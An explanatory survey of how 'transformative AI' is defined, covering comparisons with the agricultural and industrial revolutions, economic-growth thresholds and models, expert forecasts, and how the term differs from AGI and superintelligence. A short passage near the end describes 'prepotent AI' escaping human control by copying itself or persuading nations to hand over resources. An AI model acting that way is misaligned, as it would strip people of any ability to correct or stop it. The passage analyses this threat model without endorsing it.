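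Farming certainly allowed many more people to exist. In one dataset Karnofsky cites, the world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 10 million by 7000 BCE, and the farming world eventually supported hundreds of millions. Yet the change might barely show up on Muehlhauser's six measures, or even look like a decline.

A transition can therefore be "comparable" to the two revolutions without making people better off. A definition that counts farming must give weight to how many people there are, how they live, and what becomes possible afterwards.

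### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

A transition can be harmful, so a large enough disaster could count as one. Muehlhauser listed the deadliest events in recorded history that lasted three decades or less. The Black Death killed the largest share of the world's people, 9.7% by his estimate, followed by Genghis Khan's conquests at 9.5%. The Second World War killed more people than any other event on the list, but only 2.9% of a much larger population.

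None of them had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's, and none seems to have had a lasting effect even on the size of the world's population. The Second World War shows up as a small kink in a rising curve. Muehlhauser doubts that any disaster prevented an industrial revolution that was about to happen, though the chart would not show it if one had. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, but no industry followed, presumably because too many other conditions were missing.

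Muehlhauser had no precedent to go on, so he guessed. The worst disaster since industrialisation was the First World War and the 1918 influenza, which together killed about 4.1% of humanity. He chose, "somewhat arbitrarily", to start worrying seriously at a loss four times as large, or 16.4%, and rounded it to 15% to avoid false precision. In 2017 that meant about 1.1 billion people. He gave the medieval disasters less weight because they struck a world where incomes were low and roughly static. It may be easier to disrupt modern growth than it was to escape that stagnation.

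There is no particular reason to choose a factor of four over two or ten. The medieval figures are also less certain than they look. Muehlhauser's estimate of 37.7 million deaths from the Black Death is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest plausible figures, 20.9 million and 68 million. The highest would be about 17% of the people then alive, so humanity may already have lost more than 15% of its population once and recovered. The three-decade limit excludes the European conquest of the Americas, because its victims died over centuries.

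Muehlhauser doesn't treat 15% as a minimum. He says a worldwide authoritarian regime could bend the curves downwards far enough without killing a billion people. A count of deaths is therefore a poor test for an AI catastrophe that takes away people's freedom but leaves them alive.

### Two jumps in the growth rate

Robin Hanson's model puts both revolutions on a scale that doesn't depend on whether either was good. Each of Hanson's *growth modes* has its own fixed doubling time. In the version he prefers, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Output in each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

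The model also describes how one mode gave way to the next. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new, total output is:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the sum of the two. A higher a means the new mode displaces the old one more abruptly, and a value near zero means a very slow changeover. Hanson's best fit for a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

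The transition to farming was "sharp" only relative to a doubling time of centuries. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, notes that when people were growing cereals at Abu Hureyra, an early settlement in what is now Syria, almost everyone else still gathered wild plants and hunted. The industrial transition is gradual in Hanson's model. The new mode overtakes the old only in 2020, so when he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3 years, the new mode's doubling time.

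On this reading, a third transition comparable to the first two would speed up growth about a hundredfold again. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double in about eight weeks. Hanson extrapolates from his preferred version to a doubling time of roughly one to two weeks. According to the abstract of a later version of the paper, the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode of this kind within a century. A transition comparable in this sense would involve far faster growth than later growth-based definitions of transformative AI require.

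The same thin data weaken Hanson's model, since his main source is DeLong's series. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one standard set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He was mainly testing a rival theory, *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy since farming began. He found very little support for it, and thought a one-off change around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well.

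In a long reply beneath the post, a commenter defends continuous acceleration, arguing that three separate modes need more adjustable numbers than one smooth curve and fit the comparatively good data after 1500 badly. The commenter thinks people take the three modes seriously mainly because of "growth folklore" about two great revolutions. If the commenter is right, the definition of transformative AI has a problem, because a smooth curve has no separate jumps against which to measure a new one. The choice between the two views matters much less for Karnofsky's case, on Cold Takes, for taking a growth explosion seriously. He thinks that case holds up on either view, though a little less well without continuous acceleration.

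### Three levels of transformation

Most technologies that people call transformative have done far less than either revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed separate names for the different sizes of change. Their first version, in 2019, had two levels, and a later one has three:

| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
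| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

All three levels require practical irreversibility. The second differs from the first in *breadth*. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers deal with each other, but most people cook, travel and work much as they would have without them, whereas electricity changed nearly everything. The third level differs from the second in *extremity*, the size of the change relative to the time it took.

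Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level has the same name as Karnofsky's category but a much lower bar. His 2016 definition of transformative AI roughly matches their *radically* transformative AI. Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI is ten years away while one expects something like electricity and the other expects something like the arrival of farming. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hoped to reduce confusion, and their scheme helps readers who know which scheme a writer is using, but for everyone else it adds another meaning to a term that already had several.

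Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a middle level because many researchers regard radical transformation as centuries away or impossible, but might still discuss a change on the scale of electricity. People who see AI as a "normal technology" also tend to compare it to electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that policy researchers were neglecting harms of this size, such as the lasting damage that wider use of surveillance or drone swarms might do in one domain with the AI that already existed.

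The line between the upper two levels is the hardest to draw. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Muehlhauser's measures as evidence that the industrial revolution was extreme and say that electricity doesn't seem to have changed them as much. But those measures rose most in the century when electricity spread, and nobody has separated electricity's contribution from that of other causes. No single past technology is an analogue for the top level, but they suggest AI might be an exception because it is more like a method that produces a whole cluster of technologies.

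The other definitions they tabulate differ subtly. Allan Dafoe's 2018 phrase was "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Because it says "or", it covers an AI that only shifts power between states, and it doesn't tie "radical" to any historical event. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 of systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This restores a historical comparison but leaves out the agricultural revolution, and "may be" also covers systems that turn out to have much less impact. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead used the share of economically useful work that AI could take over, with 50% as one possible figure. This resembles Karnofsky's work condition and sets only a lower limit. Business consultants, meanwhile, had already begun to call the AI of the time transformative.

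### Where experts place AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked a panel of AI experts to rank AI among past technologies on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the technology of a century), agriculture at level 9 (the technology of a millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10.

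According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave AI on average a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while members of the public expected less.

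The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among those who took part both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Forecasts therefore rose within nine months, but they clustered around the level of electricity more than that of the revolutions.

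The panel's probabilities for levels 9 and 10 add up to a 35% chance that AI will rank with agriculture or higher by 2040. This figure could be higher or lower than the panel's probability of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. It could be too high because Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a summary of the first survey that gives the printing press and the industrial revolution as examples of a technology of the millennium. Those two are far apart on Muehlhauser's chart, so some of the 24% at level 9 probably belongs to outcomes well below the 2016 threshold. It could be too low because the question covers only the impact AI has had by 2040, while Karnofsky's definition also includes AI that has only set a transition in motion by then. The published averages don't show which difference is larger.

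## Transformative AI defined by economic growth

Forecasters must decide what counts as a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution before they can predict when AI will cause one. From 2020, several researchers replaced this comparison with a rate of economic growth. Statisticians publish growth figures every year, so people who otherwise disagree about AI could still agree on whether the world economy had grown by 30%.

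Economists had another reason to prefer a numerical threshold, because growth rates already appear in their models and they can work out what AI would have to do to reach a given rate. The share of tasks that AI can perform is less convenient as a measure, since the list of tasks keeps changing unless someone fixes it at a particular date, as Karnofsky did.

### The main versions

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed the best-known growth threshold in a 2020 draft report on when AI developers would have enough computing power to train a transformative system. Cotra estimated that world output grew about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy, transformative AI would be software that made the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, or about 20–30% a year.

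Cotra added that the definition refers to the growth the software would cause if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. A system that its developers withheld from use could therefore still qualify as transformative, as it could under Karnofsky's work condition.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in a 2021 report whether AI could cause *explosive growth*, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. He was studying a possible effect of AI, not defining a kind of AI, but others have used the figure as a test. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list it among the proposed signs of transformative AI and describe it as roughly ten times the average growth rate of the industrial age.

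That draft contained no threshold of its own. The three economists doubted that any one indicator would have a sharp boundary, and proposed watching many together, including wages, interest rates and the share of income that goes to workers. The published agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), seems more definite. According to Wladawsky-Berger, it defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". This most naturally means that productivity must grow three to five times as fast as usual, but giving a range as a minimum leaves unclear whether three times is enough. The threshold also depends on which country and period the average comes from.

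Many economists still define transformative AI without a number. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) repeats the comparison with the industrial revolution, "but with far greater speed and scope". The organisers of a conference at Stanford in September 2025 used a threshold based on ability. They told contributors to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of AI systems at least as able as the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field.

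*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), defines AI as transformative if it lets machines replace workers so easily that accumulating machines can drive growth without labour. Anton Korinek is also an author of the agenda and the conference introduction, so his publications contain three different tests, based on productivity, ability and how replaceable workers are.

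### What the numbers imply

An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3%, about the recent rate for the world, doubling takes 23 years. At 30% it takes 2.6 years, and ten years of growth at that rate would make the world economy nearly 14 times as large.

The 2025 test needs another step because total factor productivity leaves out the growth that comes from extra workers and machines. When productivity rises, people produce more and can afford more machines, and the extra machines raise output again. In the standard model, the long-run growth of output per worker is:

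growth of productivity / (1 − capital's share of income)

If productivity normally grows by 1% a year and capital's share of income is one third, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year. Productivity growth of 3–5% would raise that growth to 4.5–7.5%, but only after the stock of machines had caught up, which could take decades. If the workforce also grew by 1% a year, total output would grow by roughly 5.5–8.5%. Explosive growth is about 3.5 to 5.5 times as fast.

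| Version | What has to grow | Required rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent experience, for comparison | World output | About 3% a year | 23 years |
| Cotra, 2020 | World output | Ten times the recent rate, about 20–30% a year | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Davidson, 2021 | World output | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | Total factor productivity | 3–5% a year, if the average is 1% | 10–16 years for output per worker |

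Even the lowest of these would be extraordinary for a rich country. *Understanding AI and productivity*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, considers a lasting rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. After a decade this would leave GDP per person 7% higher than otherwise, which the group calls substantial but "hardly unprecedented". The 2025 test would require annual productivity growth of about 4.5%.

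On the other hand, growth may not come near 30% a year even in a future that economists regard as extreme. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes a scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Over four years that averages about 7% a year, or about 9% if the 32% excludes ordinary growth. The paper contrasts this scenario with mainstream estimates that AI will add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. A world could therefore far exceed mainstream forecasts, and arguably pass the 2025 test, while growing at less than a third of Davidson's rate.

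None of the three tests specifies how long the growth must last. A single year of 30% growth would enrich the world about as much as an ordinary decade does. But if output per worker grew at the lowest threshold, 7.5% a year, for 30 years, it would rise almost ninefold, which is close to the rise in income per person over the whole twentieth century in DeLong's figures.

### Why a ratio is not enough

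Economic growth sped up by smaller multiples in past revolutions than the tenfold figure suggests, though defining a new revolution by such a multiple seems to follow naturally from the history. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) estimated what a new industrial revolution would do to growth so that they could add AI to a standard model of the climate and the economy. For the first industrial revolution they used Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for England, which imply a factor of 2.5. For the supposed second and third they compared the growth of world output per person before and after. It rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year in the second, a factor of 2.24, and from 1.20% to 2.50% in the third, a factor of 2.08.

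The third of these is the digital revolution, which began around 1970. A threshold of "twice as fast" would include it, along with electricity and the internal combustion engine, but the 2016 definition excludes all three. It isn't even clear that computers caused the later acceleration, since much of the world's growth since 1970 came from poorer countries, especially in Asia, adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

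Raising the threshold to three or five times would exclude the first industrial revolution, because productivity growth in 1810–60 was only 2.5 times that of the two centuries before. If the baseline is instead the centuries before 1600, when productivity growth was zero, no multiple can be calculated. Cotra reached a factor of ten partly by using total world output, which includes population growth, and by comparing different dates. The three calculations measure different things, and none is wrong.

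A pure ratio also depends on how fast the economy was growing beforehand. Suppose world growth slowed to 0.5% a year as populations aged, and AI then restored it to 2.5%. Growth would be five times as fast, but life would change no more dramatically than it did in the late twentieth century. In Ye and colleagues' version of a new industrial revolution, AI raises the growth of output per person in 2100 from 1.8% to 4.1%, a factor of about 2.3. They chose their model's settings to match the historical factors, so the 4.1% is an assumption and not evidence of what AI will do.

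An absolute rate such as 30% avoids these difficulties, but neither of the original revolutions came close to it. In Hanson's model, world output took 909 years to double under farming, which is growth of less than 0.1% a year. A numerical threshold therefore has to be a ratio to capture what the two revolutions had in common, and also a high absolute rate to reliably exclude lesser changes.

### How AI could speed up growth

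Economists usually start the argument with a *production function*, a formula that relates what an economy produces to what it uses. A simple one is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26%, since there aren't enough people to make full use of the new machines. Firms can use part of their output to build more machines but not to make more workers, so labour ends up limiting growth. A rich economy keeps growing mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year since the industrial revolution.

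Now suppose that AI and robots can do everything a worker does. Workers and machines become interchangeable, so their contributions simply add up:

Y = aK + bL

Here a is the output of one machine and b is the output of one worker. Trammell and Korinek interpret a as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. For example, if a robot produces output worth half its own cost each year, its owners reinvest 70% of that output, and 5% of robots wear out each year, the stock of robots grows by 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05, or 30% a year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate without any new inventions. If the owners reinvest only 20%, the rate falls to 5%, so explosive growth from this source requires either very productive robots or a high saving rate.

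If the robots also improve each year, growth keeps accelerating. People might respond to their new wealth by saving less, but Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions saving could not fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration, unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Workers' share of income falls towards zero in either case. Wages could rise or fall, since they would be a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total.

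Land and natural resources might still limit growth, because nobody can manufacture more of them. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is a long way off. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. They therefore model land as a modest drag. If land receives 5% of income and machines have replaced all workers, capital receives the other 95%, and the same formula as before gives the growth of output:

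growth of productivity / (1 − 0.95) = 20 × growth of productivity

With human workers, the multiplier was 1.5. If total factor productivity grows by 1% a year throughout, automating all work raises economic growth from 1.5% to 20%, a more than thirteenfold increase that would satisfy Cotra's test. But the same AI would fail the test in the 2025 agenda, because productivity would still be growing by only 1% a year. A productivity test does not count growth that comes from having many more machines, although the survey treats this as the most dependable way for AI to transform the economy.

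The remaining step is research. Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation of this kind, which Ye and colleagues adapt for AI:

growth of A = θ × S × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. Ye and colleagues use β = 3.1, from an earlier study of the American economy. At that value, each time productivity doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Universities can't train researchers that quickly for long. But if AI can do the research, a laboratory can add researchers by buying computers, and a growing economy can afford more computers every year.

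If spending on automated research is a fixed share of output, growth keeps accelerating through this feedback only if machines also take over production. With β at 3.1, research has to grow about 3.1 times as fast as productivity to keep productivity growth steady. While production still needs human workers, output grows only 1.5 times as fast as productivity, so the research budget grows too slowly and the acceleration fades. If machines do the production too, output grows 20 times as fast as productivity, and growth speeds up.

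This rough calculation agrees with Trammell and Korinek's main conclusion that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The calculation leaves out the important possibility that AI researchers might make AI more efficient. The same computers would then do more research each year, and research could grow much faster than its budget.

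### The case against explosive growth

The most common objection concerns *bottlenecks*, the tasks that machines can't do or can do only slowly. Farmers, for example, became so much more productive that food became cheap, and rich countries now spend so little of their income on growing it that further improvement in farming hardly affects total growth. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. The parts of an economy that improve fastest become a small share of it, so the growth of the whole comes to depend on the parts that improve slowly.

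Suppose every unit of output needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does a share s of the work at no cost, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). AI that did half of all work would therefore at most double output, however well it did that work. For the economy to grow by 30% a year in this way, AI would have to take over about 23% of the *remaining* human work every year. Starting from half, it would be doing more than 96% of all work after ten years.

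Economists disagree about whether automation could continue at such a pace. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the debate, the economist Charles Jones argued in 2026 that "weak links" of this kind could prevent the acceleration people expect from AI, even if it automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar conclusion from a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another and human labour improves slowly. Ye and colleagues report that Jones and Tonetti estimate that AI and automation will raise output by about 4% by 2040, a gain that explosive growth would produce in less than two months.

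Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek take the opposing view in their 2026 working paper *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* They model many kinds of research that contribute to one another. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, growth can accelerate without limit despite the bottlenecks, provided AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Ruan (2026) calls Davidson's conditions "demanding" in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*.

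These results are compatible. Tasks that machines can't do eventually limit growth unless the set of such tasks shrinks fast enough. The theory can't determine whether it will, because that depends on what AI and robots turn out to be able to do. Trammell and Korinek argue that bottlenecks should shrink eventually, because wages rise as the economy grows. If machines that can do all work can be built at any price, at some point they become cheaper than people. But this could take centuries, and the argument gives no reason to expect growth of 30% in any particular decade.

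Physical experiments may be the hardest tasks to speed up. Finding out whether patients survive for five years after a treatment takes five years, however much intelligence is available to analyse the results. The economist Benjamin Jones made this case in a paper for the 2025 conference. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new products would limit the pace of innovation even if AI supplied unlimited intelligence. Jones concluded that AI able to do a wide range of research tasks would matter more than AI that was superhuman at a few.

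AI may reduce the number of experiments scientists need or help them choose better ones. Agrawal and colleagues think Jones's analysis might not fully account for algorithms that turn scientists' hunches into testable hypotheses, which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan describe in another paper from the conference. This reply is reasonable for fields in which researchers waste most of their effort on bad ideas, but much weaker where biology or a regulator causes the delay.

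The equation above already includes diminishing returns to ideas, but nobody knows whether the historical value of β would apply to AI. Economists estimated that value from decades of human research, and AI researchers might run out of good ideas faster or slower than humans. For their version of a new industrial revolution, Ye and colleagues assumed a β of 2, which means that doubling productivity would make further growth four times as hard to sustain, instead of 8.6 times with the historical value.

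Sceptics sometimes cite much lower estimates of AI's near-term economic effects. In the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.53% or 0.66% over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect it to add between 0.68 and 1.3 percentage points to growth every year. Over a decade, the second estimate is at least ten times the first, but both are far below the 2025 test. Such studies mostly extrapolate from earlier information technology or from the tasks that existing systems could help with, so they have little bearing on AI that could do nearly all work.

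Adoption can also be slow, because most firms have organised their work so that it rarely requires a genius. A country of geniuses would be no use to a firm that gave them nothing difficult to do. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made this point at the conference and expected firms to reorganise in time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in 2019 that growth figures can lag for the same reason, when they tried to explain why new technologies seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

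Slow adoption can make AI fail a growth test even if the eventual change is just as large. Suppose AI will eventually make the world ten times richer. If this takes eight years, growth averages about 33% a year and counts as explosive. If it takes 50 years, growth averages less than 5% a year, which fails Davidson's test and also Cotra's, if Cotra's is read as a measure of actual growth. Karnofsky's definition doesn't require such speed, and the original industrial revolution was slow. Cotra's condition that the software be used wherever it is profitable avoids part of the problem, but when adoption is slower than that, applying the test requires an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown if the condition had been met.

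### What a growth test misses

GDP mostly measures what people produce for sale, so it may miss other ways that AI changes the world. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argued at the conference that the statistics already miss free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If AI gave everybody an excellent doctor at no charge, measured output might fall as people stopped paying for appointments. Ruan warns that output could also rise while people lost their health, their trust in one another or their control over their own lives.

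Changes in who holds power are even harder to detect in growth figures. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in their conference paper that AI might for the first time make central planning more efficient than a market, because it could collect and process knowledge that is now scattered among millions of people. Whoever controlled the AI could then control the economy. If a government used such a system to end all opposition permanently, the economy might still grow at 3%, as it did under the previous government. The 2025 agenda includes decision-making power, geoeconomics and safety among its nine "Grand Challenges", but as possible consequences of transformative AI and not as part of the test, which is productivity growth.

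War can raise or lower economic growth. Building large numbers of autonomous weapons adds to GDP, but the destruction those weapons cause reduces it later. If AI-controlled weapons let one country conquer the rest within a year, they could meet Karnofsky's direct condition even if world output shrank.

If an AI caused human extinction, output would fall to zero, so the AI would not count as transformative under a test of actual growth unless growth had already taken off. Under Cotra's conditional wording, it could still qualify if people could profitably have used it to make the economy grow ten times as fast. But it would qualify because of the wealth it might have created, and an AI useful only for designing a lethal pathogen would not qualify.

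## How the term differs from AGI and superintelligence

Most other terms for advanced AI are defined by what the AI can do, whereas Karnofsky's comparison and the growth tests look at its effects on the world. People often use these terms interchangeably with "transformative AI", but some require far more capable AI than others, and AI could transform the world without meeting most of their definitions.

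### Superintelligence and high-level machine intelligence

Bostrom's *superintelligence* is the highest of the common ability thresholds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes his 1998 description of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His better-known 2014 definition doesn't mention the best brains but still requires a large lead over people in virtually every domain. Neither a chess program, which can do only one thing, nor a program slightly better than people at everything would qualify, although Bostrom gave no figure for how large the lead must be.

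*High-level machine intelligence* comes from surveys of AI experts and has two meanings. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky used this definition when he compared transformative AI with other terms in 2016. A separate series of surveys began that year with a much stricter definition. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An AI that could do 60% of professions as well as a typical person, at any price, would meet the 2014 definition but fall far short of the later one.

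Both versions are about ability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The answers suggest that many found this hard. The 1,714 researchers who answered the question about every *task* gave even odds that machines would reach this level by 2047. The 774 who answered a nearly identical question about every *occupation* gave even odds by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, which also appeared in their earlier surveys. One possible explanation they offer is that people thought an occupation counted as automated only if employers adopted the machines, despite the question's wording.

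### What AGI means

Mark Gubrud first used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. The AI researcher Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 as a title for a colleague's book. The term has never had one agreed meaning.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This resembles Karnofsky's work condition, which requires AI to be able to do most jobs or the work that earns half of all wages. But the charter has no clause about cost and doesn't fix the list of work at a particular date. It also requires AI to outperform people, whereas Karnofsky only required it to do their tasks. It is unclear whether the charter's definition includes physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, suspect that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics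 research division in 2021.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions and proposed a scale to replace them. It separates *generality*, the range of tasks a system can do, from *performance*, how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. The general systems on the scale can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

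| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than everybody |

Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 on the lowest of these levels. They thought most earlier definitions of AGI corresponded to Competent AGI, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso AGI. Two laboratories can therefore both announce that they are close to AGI when one means a system that matches the median professional and the other means one that matches the top 1%. Even the top level is easier to reach than Bostrom's superintelligence, because a system only has to outperform everyone by some margin, however small.

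*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to identify ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. The definition is unusually precise, but it has some strange results. One percentage point depends on using a mouse quickly, for example to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. An AI that cured every disease but lost that one point would score 99% and would not count as AGI.

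This example doesn't contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who set out to describe "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They say their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, *replacement AI*, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and cheaply that human labour becomes obsolete. Their definition of AGI doesn't include physical work.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, lists a different set of ten abilities. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. It compares AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues compared it with people skilled at each task. The median adult is far easier to match than the median skilled adult at tasks such as writing software or reading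 an X-ray. At the other extreme, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define AGI as AI that can perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", according to a table in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Their definition is close to what Bostrom called superintelligence.

Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote instead of *powerful AI*, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through the computer. Its owners could also run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as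 a person. These figures depend more on the available computing power than on the system's intelligence, but they matter a great deal for its effects, since several million extra Nobel laureates might transform the world in a way that one would not.

### Automated research and unstoppable AI

In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced a narrower idea called PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he compared it to a digital scientist that people could copy. He hoped to escape some of the "baggage" of the debate over AGI, and thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in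 history.

PASTA is broader than the research condition in the 2016 definition, which requires only that AI be able to develop one world-changing technology. PASTA may not be much narrower than AGI, because doing all the work of science involves reading, planning, arguing, managing other researchers and running experiments, which together include nearly everything an office worker does. A system that could also do AI research might soon help to build any abilities it lacked.

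The definition also doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. If automated researchers cost as much as human ones and waited just as long for experimental results, AI could take over every laboratory task and discoveries might still arrive only slightly sooner. Karnofsky expected an explosion of progress because people could make many more copies of an AI scientist than they could train human ones. Such an explosion depends on cost and on the bottlenecks that economists dispute, neither of which is part of the definition.

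Critch and Krueger define *prepotent AI* as a system whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and in a way that no group of living people could stop or reverse, even if all of them agreed to try. They regard prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI. Taken literally, their definition also requires a larger change than transformative AI does, since it compares the change with everything humanity has done to the planet, including both revolutions.

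The industrial revolution would probably not have counted as unstoppable under Critch and Krueger's test, because everybody alive in 1800 could have given up steam engines if they had all agreed to. Agreement on that scale was never likely, but Critch and Krueger assume it to separate a lack of co-operation from a lack of power.

An AI system could become prepotent by outperforming all the world's scientists and engineers together, by copying itself faster than people could respond, or by persuading nations to hand over their resources. Critch and Krueger compare rapid copying to a virus, which can kill an animal by overcoming its immune system, without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. Prepotence therefore depends on people's defences as well as on the AI, and a system that would be prepotent in one decade might be controllable in another if people were better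 prepared.

### Which terms imply which

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that any system meeting the usual definitions of AGI, superintelligence or high-level machine intelligence would probably also meet the work condition, and so would probably be transformative. "Probably" is needed because none of these abilities guarantees a transition, and a transition could also happen without them:

| Threshold | How AI could meet it without a transition | How AI could cause a transition without meeting it |
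|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Its makers isolate it and never act on its answers | AI no cleverer than an average person does most jobs cheaply |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2014 version | It can do most professions but not those with the most workers, such as farming | AI does only the best-paid ninth of the world's jobs, which earn about half of all wages |
| High-level machine intelligence, later version | Every government bans it | AI does three-quarters of all work |
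| AGI as most economically valuable work | It outperforms people but costs far more than they do | AI limited to biology ends most disease and ageing |
| AGI as a well-educated adult's cognition | Employers need robots or specialists instead | AI designs a cheap new source of energy but remembers nothing between projects |
| Powerful AI | Regulators and slow experiments hold back its discoveries | Automated surveillance makes a world dictatorship permanent |
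| PASTA | Automated research is no faster or cheaper than human research | AI automates ordinary jobs but discovers nothing |
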